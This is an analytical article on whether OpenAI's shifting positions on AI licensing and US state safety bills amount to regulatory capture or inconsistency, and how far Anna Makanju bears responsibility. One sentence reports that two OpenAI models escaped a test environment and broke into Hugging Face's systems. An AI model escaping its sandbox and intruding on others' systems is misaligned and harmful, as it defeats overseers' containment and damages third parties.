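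The charge of regulatory capture has outlasted the licensing proposal. In September 2026, when OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory safety rules, Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) still reported the criticism that regulation could favour the leading labs. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, warned that month that the rules OpenAI and its rival Anthropic support could create an oligopoly, according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026). Lonsdale is an investor in Anthropic and might profit from such an oligopoly, so self-interest explains his criticism less well than it explains Gurley's.

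### OpenAI's replies

Mollman quotes Altman telling lawmakers in May 2023 that "we don't wanna slow down smaller startups" or open-source efforts. Altman added, "We still need them to comply with things." The superintelligence post made his assurance to startups and open-source efforts more definite by proposing the exemption.

Brockman made the same point in a conversation with the French president, Emmanuel Macron, saying that frontier models should have special oversight, but not at the expense of other models, especially those of the open-source community. The Decoder took this as an indirect answer to the charge of regulatory capture. It is a good answer to the claim that OpenAI wanted every developer to need a licence, but it does not help the start-up in the invented example once its budget reaches $110 million.

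The business magazine Fast Company profiled Makanju on 11 September 2023. The Atlantic Council, a think tank where she was a nonresident fellow, summarised the profile in *Makanju featured in Fast Company on generative AI technology* (Makanju, 2023) as an account of how she promoted the technology's benefits while working with governments to reduce its risks. She later said that OpenAI did not aim to maximise profit, which addresses motive but not who would have set the threshold or whose safety practices would have become the standard.

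A former employee's account gives Makanju some support on motive. The employee told Lapowsky that before Lehane took over, OpenAI was full of high-minded intellectuals who took its mission seriously. However, the employee was anonymous and was criticising Lehane.

### Attempted capture at most

Wei and colleagues define capture as requiring a policy outcome that harms the public. Congress never enacted the licensing proposal, so under that definition critics can allege only attempted capture. Altman told Axios in 2026 that he had expected lawmakers to act after his testimony.

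Even that depends on whether the law would have harmed the public. Wei and colleagues report that scholars of capture count both catastrophic safety incidents and monopolistic markets as harms to the public interest. A licensing law might have reduced the risk of such incidents but increased the risk of monopoly. Gurley and Econlib say little about the accidents that licences might prevent, and Altman and Brockman say little about the competition that licences might suppress above the threshold. Without an estimate of either effect, nobody can say with much confidence that the proposal would have harmed the public overall.

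Wei and colleagues also interviewed AI policy experts in January and February 2024, while Makanju was running OpenAI's policy work. They held 17 interviews, mostly with Americans, and did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. Most interviewees feared that industry would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of those doubted that it was happening or would work. One was the economist who mentioned billion-dollar training runs. The other, a think-tank executive, said that developers were not yet aiming to build barriers because their products were not yet a commercial success.

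Most of the experts did not think American AI policy was already captured, and Wei and colleagues warn that the accusation can be premature while a debate is still going on. The experts were more worried about how companies influence policy. In 15 of the 17 interviews they named agenda-setting, which means steering what policymakers discuss and which solutions they consider. Altman's testimony is a good example, since he proposed a licensing agency to senators who had yet to write a law.

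Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) take a harsher view of the industry in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles, 75 of which came from Reuters. Companies and governments most often justified these instances by saying that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, or that the national interest requires a lighter approach.

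All three are arguments for fewer rules, so the study gives little support to the idea that the industry is asking for licensing. It doesn't refute that idea either, because Birhane and colleagues counted what journalists reported and say they did not set out to measure how much capture occurs. Their evidence and the interviews suggest that weakened rules are the more common danger, which makes the White Paper a more typical case than the licensing proposal.

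### How both charges could hold

The charges of capture and inconsistency could both be true. In *Governance of superintelligence*, OpenAI asked for an inspectorate for future systems but argued against licences or audits for models like those it was already selling. Eight months earlier, in the White Paper, it had asked for lighter duties on GPT-3. Critics can read the two documents together as a plan to keep duties light on OpenAI's existing products and create a barrier against future rivals.

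Descriptions of Altman from the time fit this reading. Time's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Is Pushing Past Doubts on Artificial Intelligence* calls him an outspoken advocate of regulation with his own opinions about which rules should apply to his company. Quartz called it "a smart maneuver" to welcome rules that were coming anyway and help write them. Kak made a similar point in her remark about the driver's seat.

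OpenAI was widely seen as far ahead of its rivals in 2023, so it would probably have reached the threshold and gone through the licensing process first. This would have helped OpenAI only if it found the process easier than later applicants did, which is plausible for a company that had helped to design it. But the post also suggested that leading developers might agree to limit how fast frontier capabilities grow each year. Such a limit would give companies behind OpenAI time to catch up, which is hard to reconcile with an aim of keeping them out.

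There is also an innocent explanation, which is that someone who sincerely believes present models are about as risky as other internet products, and future ones could be catastrophic, would ask for this combination of rules. OpenAI published the combination, including lighter treatment for existing models, on its website in May 2023, so the secrecy part of the inconsistency charge has to rest on what it did before then.

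### OpenAI's retreat from licensing

By 2025 OpenAI had stopped asking for licences. In March, Lehane asked the Trump administration for a "voluntary partnership between the federal government and the private sector" and for relief from state laws (Fortune, 2025). Two months later Altman told senators he wanted "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". Fortune (2025) called this testimony "worlds away" from what he said in 2023. Makanju had left the policy post before either event.

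Neither sincere concern about safety nor a wish to keep out rivals easily explains OpenAI's retreat from licensing. If the company believed in 2023 that more capable models would need licences, the progress of the next two years should have strengthened its case. If it wanted to keep out rivals, it gave up on licences after building a much larger policy team that could have lobbied for them.

Politics is probably a better explanation. The new administration favoured deregulation, and OpenAI repeatedly warned in its proposals about China and the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which would not have needed an American licence to develop its models. Birhane and colleagues name two old opponents, Brockman and Andreessen's firm, as founders of a political fund that promotes "industry-friendly policies", although OpenAI treats its employees' donations as personal.

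In June 2026 Trump introduced a form of review of AI models before release by executive order, without legislation from Congress. The order, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", asks companies to voluntarily let federal agencies examine their most powerful models, according to Hoodline's *Sam Altman Blitzes D.C. as Trump World Scrambles Over New AI Rules* (2026). Semafor's *Sam Altman goes to the Hill as OpenAI preps policy framework* puts the notice at 30 days.

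The arrangement may be less voluntary than the order suggests. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, a Lawfare article from October 2026, describes it as licensing in practice. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Both companies are leading developers, which fits OpenAI's 2023 claim that special oversight of frontier models would spare smaller companies. But a company of Anthropic's size can survive a suspension of nearly three weeks more easily than a start-up whose first frontier model is its only product.

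## OpenAI's positions on US state AI bills, and how far they concern Makanju

Congress never enacted a licensing law, but several state legislatures passed AI safety bills, and OpenAI had to decide its position on them. The first, California's SB 1047, reached the governor in 2024 as Makanju was leaving the policy post.

### SB 1047 and the case for federal rules

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047 to regulate developers of the largest AI models. They would have had to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to switch off any model they directly controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The attorney general could have held them liable if such a model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers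 and created a state Board of Frontier Models.

OpenAI opposed the bill in *Senate Bill 1047 (Wiener)*, a letter to the senator dated 21 August 2024. Only Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, signed it. He argued that chemical, biological and nuclear risks are national security matters that federal agencies have the expertise to handle, and that states would compete with those agencies for a small number of specialists. He also thought a patchwork of state laws would weaken American companies against China. He was content for states to regulate deepfakes and bias in hiring.

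Kwon supported the bill's aim and did not dispute any particular safety duty. He objected to giving enforcement powers to the attorney general and the new board, but only because they were state bodies. Wiener exaggerated only slightly when he replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", as quoted in Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024).

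Kwon also warned that companies might leave California. Fortune (2024) reported that Wiener called this a "tired argument" because the bill covered any business that offered its services to Californians, wherever it had its headquarters. That answers the point about relocation, but not the other possibility Kwon raised, that companies would stop releasing models in the state.

The next day, two former employees, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024), made the inconsistency charge in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*. They wrote that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation and that "when actual regulation is on the table, he opposes it". They said OpenAI had already agreed to most of the bill's requirements in voluntary commitments to the White House and at an AI summit in Seoul. Kwon had cited the White House commitments as a sign that federal efforts were working. Saunders and Kokotajlo said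 the bill's advantage was that it would make companies show the public that they were keeping their promises.

They also had a good answer to the argument for federal rules. Congressional leaders had said they were unwilling to pass meaningful AI regulation, and if Congress changed its mind, it could override California's law. OpenAI could therefore have backed SB 1047 as a stopgap without giving up its preference for a federal law. Anthropic had asked for changes to the bill and then concluded that it was probably beneficial on balance.

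But OpenAI did not plainly contradict itself. Altman had asked the Senate for a national or global agency, and no listener would have taken that as a promise to support every state bill. OpenAI also stated its opposition openly, in a letter copied to the governor and members of the State Assembly, so the episode lacks the secrecy that the inconsistency charge requires. The more serious problem is that OpenAI rejected an enforceable state law in favour of a federal one that did not exist, and the federal bills Kwon praised would not have put comparable duties on developers.

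Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, but his reasons differed from OpenAI's. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, though smaller ones might be as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He rejected the view that California had no role in regulating the technology's national security implications, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted". He shared the industry's worry about innovation, but the veto is weak evidence that Kwon's argument persuaded him.

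### Makanju and the opposition to SB 1047

Makanju did not sign the letter and does not appear to have commented publicly on SB 1047. Her closest statement is a LinkedIn post from about three weeks earlier, announcing that OpenAI was endorsing three federal bills. One would have given formal congressional backing to the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body that develops standards for AI. "We have consistently supported the mission of the institute," she wrote, as quoted in *OpenAI supports key senate bills shaping AI regulation* (Watson, 2024).

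The other two bills concerned AI education and researchers' access to computing power. McKay worried in *OpenAI Backs Three Key Senate AI Bills* that OpenAI's involvement might lead to rules favouring established companies. But none of the three bills proposed anything like a licence, and cheaper computing for researchers would tend to help newcomers.

In his letter, Kwon cited the same three bills as evidence of progress in Washington. Makanju is therefore directly responsible for part of his case, the support for federal action. She is not on record arguing the other part, that California should stay out, and someone can support both a federal safety institute and a state law.

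Makanju bears more responsibility as the leader of the policy team. Kwon thanked Wiener's staff for engaging with OpenAI "over the last several months", and Makanju led the team for nearly all of that time. OpenAI also says its opposition predated Lehane's appointment. She probably took part in the discussions with Wiener's staff, but what OpenAI asked for in them is not public.

However, Lehane had been on the staff since April, and a former employee told Lapowsky that Makanju's move to her next post was involuntary. OpenAI declined to comment on personnel. If the former employee is right, Makanju may have been losing influence over policy in the weeks when the company settled its public position.

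Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported that about 120 current and former employees of OpenAI and three other leading developers had signed a statement supporting the bill. Kwon had told OpenAI's staff that they were free to sign. Lapowsky's source criticized the "policy apparatus" for "attacking bills that people actually supported". The source was criticizing the team Makanju had led, but did not single her out.

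### The request for preemption in March 2025

OpenAI's position on state laws hardened after Makanju left the policy post. In March, Lehane (2025) proposed to the Trump administration a voluntary partnership that included preemption, a federal override of state laws. Companies would share information about their models with the government in return for protection from liability and from state rules on the security of frontier models. Lehane's example of such a rule was SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed more than five months earlier. Lehane conceded in a footnote that preemption would require an act of Congress.

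Lehane justified the request by pointing to 781 AI-related bills introduced in the states that year and to competition from China. Many overlapping laws are a real burden, and Meyer (2025), in *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules*, thought the industry was right to fear them. But the 781 bills included AI bills of every kind, while the preemption Lehane described concerned only frontier models, so the count is weak evidence of how many laws would have burdened frontier developers.

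The request is hard to reconcile with Kwon's August 2024 letter, in which he wrote that frontier models should be regulated at the federal level. In March 2025 Lehane proposed that companies work with the federal government "on a purely voluntary and optional basis", and that those taking part also be exempt from the state rules. A participating developer could have ended up with no binding safety rules at either the federal or the state level.

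### SB 53: what OpenAI asked for and what it later said

Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, was milder. It dropped SB 1047's liability for harms and focused on reporting and transparency, according to *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers*. The law requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, issue a transparency report when they release or substantially change a frontier model, and report critical safety incidents to the state. It also protects whistleblowers.

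On 11 August 2025, while the legislature was considering SB 53, Lehane sent Newsom a letter titled *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025). His main request was that California treat developers as compliant with its rules "when they sign onto a parallel regulatory framework" such as the EU's code of practice, or when they enter a safety agreement with a federal agency. The letter never mentions SB 53, but this request bore directly on the bill.

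OpenAI would have qualified immediately, because it had already announced that it would sign the code and had an agreement with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute.

Lehane argued that companies should not have to do the same work twice, and the European code does contain substantial safety duties. But a company could choose the federal agreement instead, and Lehane did not say what that agreement would have to include. If a developer signed the European code and then broke it, California would apparently still have had to treat the developer as compliant.

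Nathan Calvin is general counsel of Encode, a nonprofit with three full-time employees that worked on SB 53. He told Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*, that Lehane's provision could have exempted OpenAI and other large developers from the law's key requirements. The letter's text supports him. OpenAI (2025) published the letter on its own website on 12 August, the day after Lehane dated it. Goldman dates the letter's appearance on social media to early September, which might wrongly suggest that someone had exposed a private request.

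Newsom signed SB 53 at the end of September 2025 without the broad exemption Lehane had wanted. Lehane then wrote on LinkedIn that OpenAI had "worked to improve" the bill, and Calvin laughed out loud at the claim. A year later, Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) listed SB 53 among the laws that OpenAI "has supported".

"Worked to improve" is defensible if it means improvement as OpenAI saw it. Bordelon (2026), in *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*, reports that OpenAI's lobbyists had substantial input into the California law and that it largely reflects the company's preferences. "Has supported" is more misleading. OpenAI endorsed the law in 2026, but in August 2025, when its support could have helped the bill pass, it asked the governor for a way around the requirements. Lehane's 2026 post gives no indication of that request.

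Calvin also accused OpenAI of intimidation. In August 2025 a sheriff's deputy came to his home during dinner with a subpoena that the company had issued in its litigation with Elon Musk. OpenAI subpoenaed Encode and other nonprofits too. Kwon replied that subpoenas are a standard part of litigation and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding Encode, which had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments.

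Goldman reports that the demand covered all of Calvin's private communications about SB 53, while Lapowsky describes it as covering Calvin's communications with Musk, including any about the bill. If Goldman is right, the demand went well beyond funding. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great". The subpoenas are evidence of how OpenAI treated its critics, but they don't prove inconsistency or regulatory capture.

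Makanju's name does not appear on the March submission or the August letter. She was still a vice president at OpenAI, but nothing in the public record connects her to its work on SB 53 or to the subpoenas, which the company attributes to its legal team.

### The RAISE Act and Leading the Future

New York's RAISE Act also set safety rules for developers of advanced AI. Its lead sponsor was Alex Bores, a State Assembly member running for Congress. Governor Kathy Hochul had it rewritten to resemble SB 53 and signed it in December 2025. Lehane praised her for "harmoniz[ing]" the two laws, and OpenAI (2026) lists the rewritten act among the state frameworks it supports. OpenAI's lobbyists also had substantial input in New York, Bordelon reports, though their specific requests are less well documented than those in California.

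Meanwhile, the political committee Leading the Future, which Brockman helped to fund, was trying to keep Bores out of Congress. It raised $125 million in 2025, and Bores was its first target. Its advertisements attacked him partly for his former job at Palantir, which they linked to deportations, although Palantir's co-founder Lonsdale was one of the committee's donors. Bores has said that he left Palantir because of its contract with the immigration agency. He told Lapowsky that the committee had declared its opposition so early to frighten other lawmakers away from regulating AI.

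Critics can reasonably ask how OpenAI can support a law while its president, Greg Brockman, pays for a campaign against the person who wrote it. OpenAI has called Brockman's support personal. It also said in June 2026 that it does not direct Leading the Future "or have visibility into their operations", and that it had given no money to any such committee.

The statement about money is clear, and nothing in the reporting contradicts it. The statement about visibility is harder to accept, because Lapowsky reports that Lehane had input into the committee's creation and cites reporting by The Information that he informally advises it. OpenAI may mean that anything Lehane learns this way is his personal knowledge, not the company's, but that distinction is weak when he also runs its policy team. Still, giving advice does not amount to directing a campaign, and nobody has shown that OpenAI chose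 Bores as a target.

None of this concerns Makanju. The committee started a year after she left the policy post, and there is no report that she gave it money or advice.

### OpenAI turns to the states

By the spring of 2026 Lehane was promoting state laws. He planned to persuade several large states to pass near-identical laws, which would in effect give companies a national standard that Congress could later adopt. He called this "reverse federalism." OpenAI endorsed a similar Illinois bill, SB 315, that May.

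Lehane explained the plan to Bordelon by saying that states like California were going to regulate anyway, and the question was "what kind" of regulation they would adopt. He modelled the plan on the technology industry's campaign for uniform state privacy laws. Privacy advocates regarded those laws as a gift to the industry, partly because people could not sue over violations. Bordelon likewise describes the AI laws that OpenAI favours as weaker than safety advocates want, with little new liability for catastrophic harm. This suggests that the plan began as an attempt to get tolerable rules from legislatures that were going to act anyway.

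Wiener, on the other side of the debate, also saw some appeal in the idea. He said in February 2026 that SB 53 would be a "good national standard", though he did not want it to be the only one, according to Route Fifty's *California senator dings ‘ham handed’ approach to AI preemption* (2026).

In August OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter by requiring developers to strengthen their cybersecurity and to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. A month earlier, two of OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

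*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, who said the added costs could protect established companies with a regulatory "moat". OpenAI used the same reasoning a year earlier when it argued for exempting small developers from state rules: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot." Kimura's objection does not look self-serving, because his company specialises in AI control systems and might well gain from a monitoring requirement. He also thought the safeguards might be necessary.

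The objection is weaker for the law as it stands, because the main duties apply only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue.

In September Lehane called for mandatory federal requirements, limited to the few laboratories building the most capable systems. He also endorsed four more California bills, on independent safety assessments, standards for AI auditors, protections for young users of companion chatbots, and screening of orders for synthetic genes. He admitted that OpenAI had not endorsed some of these bills before, without saying which, and said it had reconsidered because of "the recent jump in capabilities".

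OpenAI still wanted Congress to override state laws on frontier safety, but its terms had changed since March 2025. Its June 2026 policy agenda supports preemption only "with a comprehensive federal framework in place", which is much closer to what Kwon had asked for in 2024.

### Inconsistency and a change of view

A company can support a rule it once opposed without being inconsistent. If it says openly that it has changed its mind, and its reason is new and relevant to its old objection, it has done what critics should want. It is inconsistent if it holds two conflicting positions at once, or changes position while claiming to have held the new one all along.

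The September endorsements mostly pass this test. Lehane admitted the change, and OpenAI's models had recently proved able to break into another company's systems. OpenAI may also have needed to repair its reputation after the Hugging Face incident, but a company almost always has some possible selfish motive for changing its position, so that alone doesn't discredit the endorsements.

The growing danger of the models fits less well as a reason for OpenAI's broader change of mind about the states. Kwon's objection to SB 1047 was that states were the wrong regulators, and more dangerous models do not make a state better qualified to deal with biological weapons. Lehane's other reason, that states must act until Congress does, answers that objection. But Saunders and Kokotajlo had made the same point in 2024, when Congress was no closer to acting. OpenAI seems to have accepted an old argument.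 Critics can fairly say that it was wrong in 2024, but this does not show that it was insincere.

Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age is a Policymercial* points out that OpenAI's 2026 proposals include audits and incident reporting, which were also in SB 1047. The article allows for a sympathetic reading, supported by Kwon's letter, that OpenAI objected mainly to a state making such rules.

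That explanation does not account for March 2025, when OpenAI asked for relief from state rules without mandatory federal rules to replace them. The company did not acknowledge the change. That August it wrote that it "has consistently argued that consistent federal guidelines" were the best approach, although Kwon had asked for federal regulation and Lehane for a voluntary programme. Of all OpenAI's positions on state law, this one comes closest to real inconsistency. However, both documents were public, and anyone could find the inconsistency by comparing them.

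OpenAI's 2024 position, which Makanju shares as head of the policy team, fits what the company had said by then about wanting a national or global regulator. It conflicts with what Lehane wrote in 2025 and 2026, but that conflict doesn't make Makanju's 2024 position inconsistent, because his statements came later.
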